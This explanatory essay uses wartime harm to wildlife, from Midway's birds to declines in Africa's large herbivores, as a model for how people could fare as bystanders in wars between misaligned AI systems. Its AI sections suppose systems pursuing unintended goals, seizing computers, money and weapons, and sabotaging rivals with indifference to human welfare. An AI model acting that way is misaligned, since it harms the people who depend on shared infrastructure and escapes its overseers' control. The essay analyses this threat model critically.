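# Wildlife in human wars as a model for how people could fare in wars between AI systems

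## What the comparison claims and where it comes from

Human wars often harm animals that have no part in them. One detailed record comes from Midway Atoll, a pair of small islands in the North Pacific that the United States Navy held throughout the Second World War. The biologists Fisher and Baldwin spent twelve days there in May 1945, counting birds and looking at what was killing them. *War and the Birds of Midway Atoll* (1946) describes foxholes where albatrosses and petrels had starved, barbed wire that had entangled albatrosses along the beaches, and a landing strip where incoming planes cut up about a dozen sooty terns. Ground vehicles killed 83 terns from one colony one night and 68 the next. Fisher and Baldwin thought bulldozers must have killed thousands of shearwaters and petrels in their burrows.

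They had gone to Midway partly to catch Laysan rails, small ground-living birds, and return them to Laysan, the Hawaiian island the species came from. They found none. Rats had escaped from ships in 1943, the year after the Battle of Midway, and overrun both Midway islands. Fisher and Baldwin judged the rats the main cause of the rail's loss. The war was only partly responsible. Rabbits that people brought to Laysan had destroyed its vegetation in the 1910s, according to the Bishop Museum's *Laysan Rail*, and BirdLife International, a conservation organisation, dates the bird's disappearance from Laysan to between 1923 and 1936. The rails that people had released on Midway were the last.

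Other species fared very differently from one another. An earlier observer estimated that there were 500,000 Bonin Island petrels in 1941, and Fisher and Baldwin estimated 25,000 four years later. The population probably fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain because both figures are rough and the second comes from a visit after the petrels' nesting season. Fairy terns on the larger island seem to have increased from about 3,000 to 15,000 over the same period.

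Several writers on artificial intelligence have imagined people in roughly the position of those birds. Powerful AI systems would fight one another over something that did not concern people, and people would suffer, as wildlife does in human wars, because they live where the fighting happens. In this comparison, a belligerent is a party fighting a war, and a bystander species is one that lives where others fight, has no part in the dispute and cannot decide its outcome. The United States and Japan were the belligerents on Midway, and the rail was a bystander species, as humanity would be in a war between AI systems.

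### Indifferent harm

The comparison concerns indifferent harm, which is serious harm to a group by agents who do not aim to harm it and give its welfare little or no weight. It therefore does not require AI systems that hate people. Harm is hostile when the agent aims to cause it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would mind if the victims escaped unhurt and everything else went to plan. A pilot landing on Midway would have lost nothing if every tern had cleared the runway in time, but an army that sets out to exterminate a people fails if they escape.

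Real cases can mix hostility, indifference and concern. The men on Midway disliked the wedge-tailed shearwater for its moaning call, and Fisher and Baldwin report that they deliberately tramped down its burrows and persecuted the adults. That looks like hostility, though perhaps the men mostly wanted quiet. The garrison wasn't completely indifferent to the birds either. Somebody filled in many of the foxholes to save birds, and the island's newspaper called the seabirds "the best entertainment we have on this island". The weight given to others' welfare comes in degrees, and even a little can prevent a good deal of harm when prevention is easy.

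Harm to bystanders also differs in how it comes about. Incidental harm is a side effect of the fighting, as when a mine laid for soldiers kills a deer. A driver who runs over a hedgehog on the way to work does the same kind of harm. Nearly all the harm that Fisher and Baldwin saw was incidental, including the harm that rats did to rails on Midway, which nobody intended. Harm can be incidental even when someone aims a weapon at the animal. *British Navy Torpedoed Whales*, a Military.com item about the journals of a ship's crew, reports that British sailors in the Falklands War targeted whales they had mistaken for enemy submarines.

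Exploitative harm happens because the victim's body or home is useful, as when an angler takes a trout home for supper or an armed group kills elephants for meat and ivory. A wartime example comes from Wake Island, another Pacific atoll, which Japan captured in December 1941. Scientific American's *Memorializing the Wake Island Rail* recounts that the American navy cut off the garrison's supplies in 1944 and the soldiers ate whatever they could catch, including a flightless rail that lived nowhere else. Olson and Rauzon (2011), in *The Extinct Wake Island Rail Gallirallus wakensis*, attribute its extinction to thousands of starving troops, together with construction and bombing that destroyed its habitat. BirdLife International's *Wake Island Rail Hypotaenidia wakensis* (2024) notes that the bird had likely lived alongside rats since prehistoric times, so they probably had little to do with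 its extinction.

The soldiers on Wake killed the rails deliberately, for food, but were indifferent to whether the birds survived. A shipment of rice would have served them as well or better. Exploitative harm is intentional killing of this kind, in which the victim's suffering or death is not the goal.

Loss of protection is harm that follows when those who kept other dangers away stop doing so, as when a shepherd takes a job in town and foxes kill the lambs. In war the missing protectors are often park rangers, as at Gorongosa in Mozambique, where civil war drove out the staff. In a minor case on Midway, the people in charge kept mammal pets off the islands before the war, but by 1945 Fisher and Baldwin listed dogs among the birds' troubles. Loss of protection is the easiest of these harms to overlook because the belligerents may never touch the victim. It can happen only where someone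 was protecting the victim beforehand.

### Misaligned AI systems, and wars among them

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers and the people it affects did not want. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than by writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something that only happened to accompany the reward during training. A misaligned system need not be malicious. One with the task of raising a company's sales could be misaligned because it raises them by means that no one at the company would accept.

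In a conflict among misaligned AI systems, two or more systems with incompatible goals would use force or sabotage against each other. To do this, they would need to control resources such as computers, money, factories, robots and perhaps weapons. Some of the conflict might look like an ordinary war, and some might consist of attacks on the data centres, power supplies and networks that a rival runs on, many of which people also use.

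A war between AI systems differs from the more familiar fear of a war between countries that have handed their weapons to software. *The Future of AI Is War* (Klare, 2023) describes the American military's plan to link its sensors and weapons through AI systems that recommend targets, along with similar projects in Russia and China. Klare imagines these "robot generals" misreading each other and escalating faster than any officer could intervene, much as automated trading drove stock prices down by 10 percent in the crash of 6 May 2010. He writes that human extinction "could be the collateral damage". That phrase fits the wildlife comparison better than his scenario does, because in the scenario AI systems make mistakes while fighting their governments' wars. The belligerents are still states, and the people who die are largely those states' own citizens, who could in principle have decided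 not to build the system.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a different kind of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, where he asks when AI systems and humanity might fight each other. People would be a belligerent in that war, and their enemy would have to take account of what they do. Although bystanders are safer in some ways because no one is trying to defeat them, they are also worse off in some ways because no one has a reason to make peace with them.

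### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the weak suffer when the strong fight is much older than computers. In an East African proverb, the grass suffers when elephants fight. The proverb fits the comparison because the fighters are powerful and harm a bystander without malice toward it. It does not explain how the damage happens or how much of it there is. It also leaves out the damage done in peacetime. Elephants eat grass even when they are not fighting, so measuring the harm from a fight requires subtracting what they would have eaten anyway.

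Frank Wilczek, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 2004, applied the structure to AI in a very short story, *Reality Bytes* (2015). The narrator, telling a history from the future, recalls that people once feared extermination by a malignant superintelligence. The fear was "off the mark", because humans had nothing such a machine would want. Instead, rival AIs fought wars with each other, and humans "suffered collateral damage".

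The story has three wars, and people have a different role in each. The first starts when two retailers' delivery drones, built to seek market dominance, begin sabotaging each other and then wrecking warehouses. It kills 137 people and sets the world economy back five years. This is the most suggestive part of the story for the wildlife comparison, because few people die directly but the damage to what everyone lives on is enormous. The second war grows out of national rivalry, and autonomous armies fight it until teenage hackers disable what remains of them. People are hardly bystanders in this war, since they built the armies for their own quarrels and some of them end it. In the third, a military AI attacks a civilian AI that has rejected its advances, and nuclear devastation follows.

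Wilczek then reveals that the history comes from the trailer for a virtual-reality game from 2115, and that the time traveller who brought it back wants to warn people about virtual reality. The story is an early, concise statement of the bystander position, but it isn't a forecast and contains no ecology.

The military essay *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) examines, from the soldier's perspective, where people stand in relation to the "loop" of combat decisions. At present, a human is usually in the loop and approves what a weapon does. As systems get faster, the human moves onto the loop, watching and able to interrupt, and later falls behind it, unable to keep up. Zweibelson writes that future battlefields may push human decision makers and operators to the sidelines or remove them altogether.

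The title of Zweibelson's essay refers to speed, not to whales harmed in war. It borrows a remark by Elon Musk that human speech will sound to an advanced computer like slow wheezing, rather like whale sounds. The sidelined humans in the essay are not quite bystanders, because Zweibelson allows that human populations may still be the targets of a war they no longer conduct. In his most extreme case, a single superintelligence governs all people as its wards and has no rival to fight.

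The fullest comparison with ecology comes from an Effective Altruism Forum essay that is not about war between AI systems. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* considers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and asks how species of unequal power usually get along. The author argues that they often cooperate, as people do with bees, or keep out of each other's way, as people and jellyfish do. Most often, the stronger species ignores the weaker. Human inattention has been mostly harmless to plankton but ruinous to many rainforest plants and animals, because people wanted something that conflicted with those species' survival. The author concludes that catastrophe for humanity is possible but unlikely. However, the examples come from ordinary relations between species, and a species that does well when a stronger one ignores it in peacetime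 might do badly once the stronger one goes to war.

A reader's comment under another online essay, about AI takeover, comes closest to this exact comparison. The commenter wrote, in one sentence, that human wars might eventually benefit some animals, but that this does not much change the fact that humans hold most of the power to shape the world. No published work appears to go further and compare what ecologists have measured in war zones with a possible war among AI systems.

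### The argument in four premises

Because none of these writers spells out the reasoning, it is easy to accept or dismiss the comparison whole. As an argument it needs four separate premises:

1. Powerful AI systems fight one another.
2. They give human welfare little or no weight.
3. People depend on things that the fighting destroys or withdraws.
4. People cannot stop the fighting, escape it or bargain for their safety.

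If all four are true, people suffer indifferent harm. How much they suffer is a further matter, and extinction does not follow automatically.

It is far from obvious that AI systems would fight at all, and counts of animals in war zones don't help settle the question. Goldstein uses a bargaining model of war, a standard tool in political science. In this model, war harms both sides, so two rivals can usually find some division of what they want that both prefer to fighting. They fight when they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both failures are especially likely between AI and humanity, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Between two AI systems, these failures could be more likely or less likely. The systems might be able to inspect each other's workings and commit themselves in ways that governments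 cannot, or they might be as opaque to each other as they are to us.

The wildlife cases also have little bearing on the premise about welfare. The sailors on Midway cared somewhat about albatrosses, but whether an AI system would care about people depends on how developers train it and what goals it acquires.

The comparison assumes that those caught up in a war cannot stop it, escape it or bargain with those fighting it. This is true of animals almost by definition. A flightless rail on an atoll could neither leave nor bargain. People can negotiate, choose sides, move away, or switch off a power station, and Wilczek's teenage hackers ended a war. If people keep even some of these powers, the comparison with wildlife is too pessimistic.

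The wildlife evidence is most useful on the remaining point, dependence. Ecologists can measure what armies destroy or take, how fast animal numbers fall, and how often they hold steady or rise. They can also trace the causes, which may be far from the fighting. On Midway, the worst single harm came from rats that left ships a year after the battle. But a count of dead animals does not measure the war's effect, because some of them might have died without it, and the proverb about elephants is incomplete for the same reason. Rats might still have reached the last Laysan rails in peacetime, some years later and on a merchant ship.

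## Statistics across Africa and the world: does more war mean fewer animals?

To measure the harm war does to wildlife, researchers have to compare places at war with places at peace, and they need enough of both that one unusual case doesn't decide the result. In *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, Daskin and Pringle say they know of only two large statistical studies of how war affects wildlife trends. One is their own study of large plant-eating mammals in Africa's parks and reserves, published in *Nature* in 2018. The other, *Mammal and bird species ranges overlap with armed conflicts* (Mendiratta, Osuri and colleagues, 2021), compares maps of fighting with maps of where the world's land mammals and birds live. In both, more war is associated with more decline. The African study is the stronger evidence because it uses counts of animals.

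### How the African study worked

Joshua Daskin, an ecologist, began the work after a 2012 visit to Gorongosa, a national park in Mozambique where most of the large animals had died in a civil war. He wondered whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. Case studies suggested that war could either harm wildlife or protect it. In *Wildlife declines where wars rage*, his own account of the research, he mentions soldiers who killed elephants to trade ivory for weapons, but also a war that apparently made the savanna too dangerous even for poachers.

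Daskin and Robert Pringle, his doctoral adviser at Princeton, chose large herbivores such as elephants, buffalo and wildebeest partly because people hunt them. Daskin told Princeton Alumni Weekly that these animals are "essentially walking stores of meat" for people who are short of food. The results therefore concern the animals that hungry or armed people are most likely to kill. Even a war that wiped out a park's buffalo might have little effect on other animals there, such as frogs.

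Hardly anyone had counted the same animals through both peace and war, so Daskin had to piece trends together. According to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018), he searched nearly 500 sources for estimates of a species' numbers in the same protected area in at least two different years. He and Pringle compiled 253 population trends for 36 species in 126 protected areas across 19 countries between 1946 and 2010.

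They expressed each trend as a population growth factor, written λ (lambda), which is the number by which a population is multiplied each year. A λ of 1 means that births and arrivals exactly replace deaths and departures, and anything below 1 means decline. With a first count N₁ and a second count N₂ made t years later,

λ = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t)

If a park had 1,000 buffalo in one survey and 737 ten years later, λ is 0.737 to the power of one tenth, or 0.97. The calculation assumes steady change between the counts, so a herd that crashed in one bad year and then held steady for nine would have the same λ. Counting errors matter more when the surveys are close together. If the second survey misses a tenth of the animals, λ comes out about 0.01 too low over ten years but about 0.05 too low over two.

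Daskin and Pringle also calculated the conflict frequency for the same interval, which is the share of years with armed conflict in that place. A park with counts in 1970 and 1990, and fighting in five of the twenty years between, would have a conflict frequency of 0.25. The Wildlife Society's *Human conflict kills wildlife as well* reports that the dates and locations of conflicts came from databases kept by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. These databases placed conflicts on a map grid, and Daskin and Pringle used every square that overlapped a park, so fighting some distance outside the boundary could count.

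They then compared regression models, equations that each predicted λ from a different mix of variables, such as conflict frequency alone or conflict frequency and the species' body mass. Adding a variable never makes an equation fit the existing data worse, even if the variable is irrelevant, so such comparisons penalise an equation for each variable it uses. The best model for the whole period contained conflict frequency, body mass and the size of the protected area, but only conflict frequency had a statistically significant effect. The result for body mass is a little surprising, since large animals breed slowly and one might expect them to suffer more from hunting.

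Daskin and Pringle tested more rival explanations in a separate analysis of 172 wildlife trends from 1989 to 2010. They added human population density, national corruption scores, drought, urban land, travel time to the nearest city, mineral deposits and the number of people killed in the fighting. Conflict frequency still predicted decline. This shorter period leaves out the wars of the 1960s and 1970s, so those wars alone cannot explain the link between conflict and decline. The only other clear relationship was that wildlife did better where more people lived, which was unexpected. Perhaps parks in populated regions attract more visitors and staff, but the analysis does not establish the reason.

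Daskin and Pringle also checked whether parks near one another had similar unexplained trends, in which case the parks would not be fully independent evidence. They found little sign of this. One trend had an unusually large influence on the 1989–2010 model, but removing it made no important difference to the result.

### Slow decline, and few total collapses

Conflict touched 71 percent of Africa's protected areas at least once between 1946 and 2010. A quarter of them averaged nine or more years of conflict, and in Chad, Namibia and Sudan the average protected area had 20 or more.

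Where there was no conflict, the average population was almost exactly stable. The population growth rate (λ) fell as conflict became more frequent, and nearly every population was declining in the places with the most conflict. Average λ was significantly below replacement even where conflict occurred in only one year out of every 20 to 50.

That threshold is the lowest level of conflict at which the decline was distinguishable from chance. The average peaceful population was only just replacing itself, so any harm from conflict would push the average below 1. The threshold does not mean that the decline at that point was steep, or that a single year of fighting leads to decades of decline in a park.

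A shallow decline can still do great damage if it continues. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.97, so the population loses 3 percent a year. That loss would be hard to detect from one year to the next in most wildlife surveys. After ten years, 74 percent of the animals remain, and after about 23 years, half do. After 65 years, the length of the study, about 14 percent would be left.

Yet Daskin and Pringle found that populations rarely collapsed completely. Even Gorongosa kept remnants of its main herbivores, and those have since multiplied. More recent evidence from South Sudan also suggests that animals can persist through long wars. Mongabay's *In war-torn South Sudan, giraffes retain a surprisingly healthy gene pool* (2026) reports that giraffes there are genetically healthy and still interbreed with nearby populations after decades of conflict. This doesn't show how many giraffes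 survived, because a long-lived species like the giraffe can lose many animals before it loses much genetic variety.

### Why the death toll made no detectable difference

Daskin and Pringle found that parks with frequent conflict tended to lose wildlife, but that the intensity of a conflict, measured by the number of people it killed, had no statistically detectable effect on animal trends. Hugh Possingham, then chief scientist at the Nature Conservancy, who was not involved in the study, told Princeton University that the "mere presence" of conflict seemed to be a strong predictor of the losses, though one might have expected its scale to drive them.

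Daskin attributes most of the harm to the disruption of society, which leaves a country less able to organise and pay for conservation. Rangers, for example, might abandon a park and stop enforcing hunting laws as readily after 20 deaths nearby as after 2,000. If this is right, disruption matters more than firepower, and a low death toll is weak evidence that bystanders are safe. The delivery-drone war in Wilczek's story, for instance, would look minor by its death toll.

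But the null result does not prove that disruption is what matters. A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in 172 trends from parks that differ in many ways. Counts of battle deaths in remote areas are also rough, and random errors in a measurement tend to hide its relationship with other variables.

Human deaths are also a poor measure of how firepower affects animals. Bombing an empty forest might destroy much habitat without killing anyone, and a massacre in a town might leave the neighbouring park untouched. Armies and militias fought most of the African wars in this period mainly with light weapons, so we can infer little from the result about what heavy bombardment would do.

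If failing institutions do the damage, as Daskin proposes, then corruption and bad government should predict wildlife decline, but none of the measures he and Pringle tried in the same study did. Those measures may be too coarse, since a national corruption score cannot distinguish a well-run park from a neglected one in the same country. Disruption is still the most plausible explanation of the statistics, but they don't demonstrate it, and the better evidence for it comes from studies of particular wars.

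### Did war cause the declines?

Daskin acknowledges in *Wildlife declines where wars rage* that rapid human population growth, poverty and institutional decay go together with both armed conflict and threats to wildlife. A failing government might lose control of its parks and its provinces at about the same time, and animals would then decline during the war without the war being the main reason. Possingham similarly suggests that conflicts may indicate broader social problems that are the primary drivers of the losses. Causation could also run in reverse. Bruno Oberle, then head of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), said that the degradation of nature makes conflict more likely, according to CTV News' *Gorilla among over 200 endangered species threatened by conflict*.

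The 1989–2010 analysis deals with part of this problem by including corruption, drought and population density. A stricter test is to compare each place with itself before and after fighting starts, which removes the effect of anything permanent about the place. This can be done with records of dead elephants from 77 sites in 39 African and Asian countries, where rangers on patrol note whether poachers killed each elephant they find. Between 2002 and 2014, a new conflict within 100 kilometres of a site raised the poached share of carcasses by 6 to 10 percentage points, from an average of 47 percent. Poaching had been roughly constant in the years before, so a collapse already under way is an unlikely explanation. The rise also remains after allowing for anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a coup. Elephants are only one species, and an unusually valuable one, but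 these records make it unlikely that background conditions explain the whole link between war and decline.

The shortage of counts is harder to work around. Biologists prefer to work where it is safe, so data are scarcest in the places that matter most for this question. War can also interrupt ongoing research. The war in Iran that began in February 2026 has hindered wildlife research and damaged educational facilities, according to Mongabay's *War heightens isolation of Iran's scientists* (2026).

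The data come mostly from a handful of countries. Daskin and Pringle report that South Africa, Tanzania, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Uganda supply 81 percent of the data on Africa's large herbivores, carnivores and primates in the Living Planet database, a large and widely used collection of wildlife counts. An earlier study of African parks by Ian Craigie and colleagues took 76 percent of its data from four countries. Much of West Africa and the Congo Basin has few or no reliable counts. Even within the well-studied countries, biologists have surveyed famous places such as the Ngorongoro Crater and Kruger National Park hundreds of times, but many smaller reserves hardly at all.

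It is hard to tell which way this distorts the African result. If nobody returned to the parks that fighting had emptied, the study understates the losses. But people may be keener to count animals after a war where they already suspect a disaster, which would exaggerate the losses. The finding that total collapse is infrequent is probably the most vulnerable, because a species' disappearance can be recorded only if someone goes back to look.

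The study also compares war with a rather good kind of peace. All the animals in it lived in protected areas, where governments and charities try to keep them alive, and stable numbers in a peaceful park partly reflect that effort. Daskin and Pringle expect war to do even more damage outside parks, but say that data to test this are scarce. One could also argue that war does less damage there, because the animals have no protection to lose. An antelope on unfenced farmland might be doing badly whether or not there is a war.

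These problems make the size of the effect uncertain and limit how far it generalizes to other animals and continents, but they aren't good reasons to think that war is harmless to large African mammals.

### Conflict across the ranges of mammals and birds

Mendiratta and colleagues covered far more species, with less information about each. They compared maps of conflicts from 1989 to 2018 with maps of species' ranges. Conflict had occurred somewhere within the ranges of at least 4,291 land mammal species (78 percent) and 9,056 land bird species (85 percent).

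Those percentages mean little on their own, because a bird whose range stretches from Spain to Siberia would count as overlapping with conflict if there were one clash anywhere in that range. Mendiratta and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, which counted only species with conflict across at least half of their range and in at least 15 of the 30 years. About 4 percent of all species and between 5 and 7 percent of threatened species met it.

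They then used the Red List, IUCN's catalogue of species and their extinction risk. Among threatened species, overlap with conflict was associated with declining populations. Hunting and habitat loss were also more prominent among the threats that assessors had recorded for species in conflict areas. This fits the African findings but is weaker evidence. A Red List trend often shows only that a species is decreasing, not how fast, and sometimes rests on expert judgement. Wars and heavy hunting are also both common in poor tropical countries, so some association would probably appear even if war did no harm.

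Under the strict measure, 225 mammal species and 390 bird species were heavily exposed, 615 in total, according to *Armed Conflicts a Threat to Wildlife* from the Wildlife Conservation Society, whose Indian branch took part in the research. The Red List at the time listed conflict as a threat to only 107 mammal and bird species, according to Mongabay-India's *Impact of armed conflicts on wildlife underestimated* (2021). The gap was widest for birds, with only 20 species listed.

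Assessors do seem to have overlooked war in many cases, but the difference between the two totals is not a count of mistakes, because they measure different things. The 615 species live where there has been a lot of fighting, whether or not it hurt them. A small forest bird might live through decades of insurgency with little trouble if nobody hunts it or cuts down its trees, while one militia could endanger a species whose range has mostly been at peace. CTV News reports a higher total from IUCN, which listed 219 species as facing threats from "war, civil unrest and military exercises". That total is not limited to mammals and birds, and it includes threats from exercises, which armies also hold in peacetime.

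Abishek Harihar, one of Mendiratta's co-authors, told Mongabay-India that places that have had conflict tend to have it again, and gave the disputed border between India and Pakistan as an example. In Africa, the frequency of conflict predicted wildlife decline. If that result holds more widely, repeated conflict is bad news for the species that live in those places.

### Wars in biodiversity hotspots

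Thor Hanson and colleagues studied where wars happen rather than what wars do. *Warfare in biodiversity hotspots* (2009) covers 34 regions that conservationists call hotspots because they contain many species found nowhere else and are under heavy threat. They examined 146 wars fought between 1950 and 2000, of which 118 took place in hotspots, according to Scientific American's *Modern wars fought mostly in biodiversity "hot spots"*. More than 90 percent of the wars were in countries that contain a hotspot. Mongabay's *80% of wars between 1950-2000 took place in biodiversity hotspots* (2009) reports that 23 of the 34 hotspots saw warfare.

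Daskin notes in *Wildlife declines where wars rage* that biodiversity hotspots had about five times as many major conflicts as their area alone would predict. Part of the reason may be that a region qualifies as a hotspot partly because people are putting pressure on its wildlife, and wars also happen where there are people. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the wars harmed the hotspots, but it does show that when war harms wildlife, the victims will often be species that live nowhere else, as with the Wake Island rail.

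The count also leaves out small wars, because Hanson and colleagues included only conflicts that killed more than 1,000 people. If Daskin and Pringle are right that the death toll matters little, that threshold excludes many conflicts that could have seriously harmed animals.

### Wildlife also declines in peacetime

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives the most widely quoted figure for wildlife loss, an average decline of 73 percent in monitored wildlife populations between 1970 and 2022. The figure comes from the Living Planet Index, which covers mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians in countries at war and at peace, so it does not isolate the effect of war.

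The 73 percent figure is an average of changes in separate populations, not the share of the world's wild animals that has been lost. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that researchers work out a rate of change for each of 35,803 populations and then take the geometric mean, giving some populations more weight than others. A geometric mean multiplies values together and takes a root, whereas an ordinary average adds them and divides. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another rises from 100 to 190, there are still 200 animals in all. The populations have changed by factors of 0.1 and 1.9. The square root of 0.1 × 1.9 is about 0.44, so an unweighted index of this kind would show a decline of 56 percent.

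Severe declines can therefore lower the index sharply even when many populations are doing well. Ritchie reports that 50 percent of the populations were declining, 43 percent were increasing and 7 percent were stable. Spread evenly over 52 years, the average decline of 73 percent corresponds to a λ of about 0.975.

For Africa the average decline was 80 percent, according to Mongabay's *Africa's monitored wildlife populations declined 80% since 1970, new report says* (2026). This gives a λ of 0.97, the same as in the earlier example. It would be wrong to attribute the decline to Africa's wars, because Latin America and the Caribbean had the largest regional decline, 95 percent, and have probably had less war than Africa since 1970. Monitored populations declined by 39 percent even in North America, which was at peace throughout, according to WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size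 of global wildlife populations* (2024), the announcement of the previous edition. The North American decline might be larger if the index began earlier, because people there had already destroyed a great deal of wildlife by 1970.

Comparisons between editions also require caution. Africa's figure rose from 76 percent in the 2024 edition to 80 percent in the 2026 edition, but this doesn't mean that the continent's wildlife shrank that much further in two years. Ritchie explains that the whole trend line shifts when researchers add data, and the 2026 edition has 14 percent more African populations than the one before.

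The 2026 report lists habitat destruction and degradation more often than any other pressure, and farmers, loggers and builders in peaceful countries do much of this damage. This is consistent with the stable herds in Africa's peaceful parks, since the index also covers fish, frogs and unprotected land. But it means that war has to be compared with the damage people do in peacetime. Where peace brings new roads, farms and mines, a war that halts them could leave some animals better off even while soldiers shoot others. Daskin and Pringle similarly conclude that war has sometimes sheltered wildlife only because people do so much damage in ordinary times.

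## Reviews of case studies: how war leads to the loss of animals

The African statistics show that animals decline where wars are frequent, but not what kills them. Finding that out requires a close look at particular wars. *War and wildlife* (Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues, 2016) collects 144 case studies from around the world that do this, drawn from academic journals and the grey literature (reports that governments, charities and research groups publish outside journals).

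Gaynor and colleagues then searched each study for pathways, or causal routes from a war to a change in animal numbers or habitat. Soldiers shooting antelope for food is one pathway, and refugees cutting down trees for firewood is another. They identified 24 pathways and counted how many studies mentioned each. Ten are tactical, meaning they arise from military operations or from the effort to feed and pay for an army. The other 14 are non-tactical and arise from war's effects on the rest of society. Eighteen of the 24 harm wildlife and six help it.

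### The main groups of pathways

Weapons are the most obvious cause of harm. Thirty studies mention mines, bombs or chemicals killing animals, such as elephants in Angola and mountain gorillas in Rwanda. Twenty-three mention armies deliberately damaging the environment to gain an advantage, as American forces did when they sprayed defoliants on Vietnam's forests. *How Conflict Brings Biodiversity to the Brink* (Paul, 2026) describes bare hillsides in a forest reserve in southern Armenia, where Armenian and Azerbaijani military positions face each other. A local official alleged that Azerbaijani forces had cleared trees for positions and roads. Paul also saw signs of felling near Armenian installations. Nobody has independently verified how much forest has been lost.

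Military operations also harm animals in less direct ways. Armies use remote parks as bases, and guns spread among civilians. During Ethiopia's civil war, people throughout the country hunted with guns from the black market. Occasionally an army helps animals by accident. Soldiers on the Kinmen Islands, off the Chinese coast, built ponds for drinking water that became habitat for an endangered turtle.

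Combatants eat wildlife in 27 of the studies, and in 19 they sell valuable animal products such as ivory to finance the fighting. Gaynor and colleagues group these uses with political ones. In 2007, advancing Congolese rebels threatened to kill Virunga National Park's gorillas if officials retaliated. Other combatants in the country promised to protect northern white rhinos to win sympathy abroad.

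War also weakens the institutions that look after wildlife. The most common pathway is weaker enforcement of conservation rules, which 67 studies, just under half, mention. Daskin and Pringle report that poaching of rhinos, tigers and blue sheep spiked during Nepal's civil war of 1996–2006 as enforcement declined. Foreign supporters may leave, and communities may stop following their own rules about hunting and cutting wood, as happened in the forests of eastern Afghanistan. The damage can also outlast the war. In Kosovo, the authorities had barred ethnic Albanians from higher education, which left few people with the training to do conservation research.

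Fighting drives people from their homes, and they need food and fuel wherever they end up. Refugees in north-western Tanzania commonly hunted wild animals for meat, and Afghan refugees in Pakistan cut wood faster than it could grow back. People who flee also leave land empty. Wildlife gains when danger keeps people out, and this refuge effect appears in 35 studies and is by far the most common benefit.

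People who stay home may have to change how they make a living. A farmer who might have to flee before the harvest has little reason to plant, but can sell wild meat or firewood the same week they get it. War also changes the wildlife trade. American soldiers in Afghanistan created new routes for wildlife products by buying and transporting furs, while dangerous roads stopped the trade in wild meat from Sierra Leone to Liberia.

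### What the counts can and cannot tell us

Ninety-four percent of the studies mention at least one harmful pathway and 33 percent mention at least one beneficial one, so at least 27 percent mention both. These are percentages of studies, not of animals, and a study that mentions both may not show which mattered more. Daskin and Pringle wonder whether the benefits are as rare as they seem or whether scholars and journalists under-report them.

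Gaynor and colleagues conclude that social, institutional and economic changes are the most commonly cited causes. In *Armed conflict catches animals in the crossfire*, Gaynor (2016) goes further and attributes the most devastating effects to social upheaval. The counts support the first claim better than the second. The eight most common pathways are all non-tactical, but 81 studies mention at least one military tactic, about as many as mention changing institutions (83), the movement of people (81) or altered livelihoods (84). A pathway's rank also depends on how finely Gaynor and colleagues divided the causes. If they had combined weapons and deliberate environmental damage into one pathway, it might have come second. And a cause that appears in many studies may not have killed many animals.

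Few of the studies tested cause and effect, so Gaynor and colleagues included any pathway that data, interviews or anecdotes suggested. A biologist who knows that the rangers left before the elephants disappeared will naturally suggest that one led to the other, which is probably right in many cases but easy to get wrong. Daskin and Pringle write that Garamba National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, lost its northern white rhinos after anti-poaching efforts broke down during conflicts in the 1990s. Gaynor and colleagues cite an assessment of the same park that linked war to more hunting for meat, yet found that patrols had continued throughout. The two accounts may concern different years or different kinds of poaching. Even so, someone who knew only that Garamba had lost animals in wartime might have blamed missing patrols for all the losses.

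The case studies are also not independent. The 67 African studies cover only 14 conflicts, so a single war can be counted several times for the same pathway. Europe has too few studies to show any pattern, although its wars can have similar effects. In Ukraine, protected areas have lost staff and equipment, according to *Conservation Policies Must Address an Overlooked Issue*. Large mammals, especially apes and elephants, get most of the attention. About 1 percent of the studies that cover animals, rather than only their habitat, discuss invertebrates.

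Because of this imbalance, the main conclusion about the importance of social disruption rests largely on studies of long civil wars in places with big animals that people want to eat or sell. In the Middle East, where half of the studies concern wars between states, the most common pathway is killing by mines, bombs and chemicals, which 11 of the 17 studies mention. In studies of birds, fish and other non-mammals, weapons and deliberate environmental damage come up as often as weak enforcement.

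### Later evidence

In *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues (2020) looked for these pathways in the Angolan civil war of 1975–2002. They interviewed 115 experienced hunters around Quiçama National Park. All the hunters mentioned the spread of automatic rifles and ammunition. Seventy percent mentioned that the park had lost its budget for anti-poaching patrols, 69 percent military bases inside conservation areas, and 25 percent new settlements of displaced people. Hunting increased during ceasefires, when hunters were less afraid of running into guerrillas.

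Braga-Pereira and colleagues agree with Gaynor and colleagues that most of the harm was indirect. They present this as agreement that the main causes were non-tactical, but they count the spread of rifles as non-tactical, whereas Gaynor and colleagues class both the spread of arms and the use of parks as bases as tactical. In Quiçama, people with guns did far more damage than bombs did, though hunters may well notice the effects of guns more than other effects.

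Daskin and Pringle's own review supported the intuitive idea that war increases hunting, but mostly did not support the idea that war reduces land clearing because economies slow and people leave. Between 1992 and 2015, tropical forest disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict as in peaceful ones. That comparison did not control for population density or how easily people could reach the forest, which might explain part of the difference.

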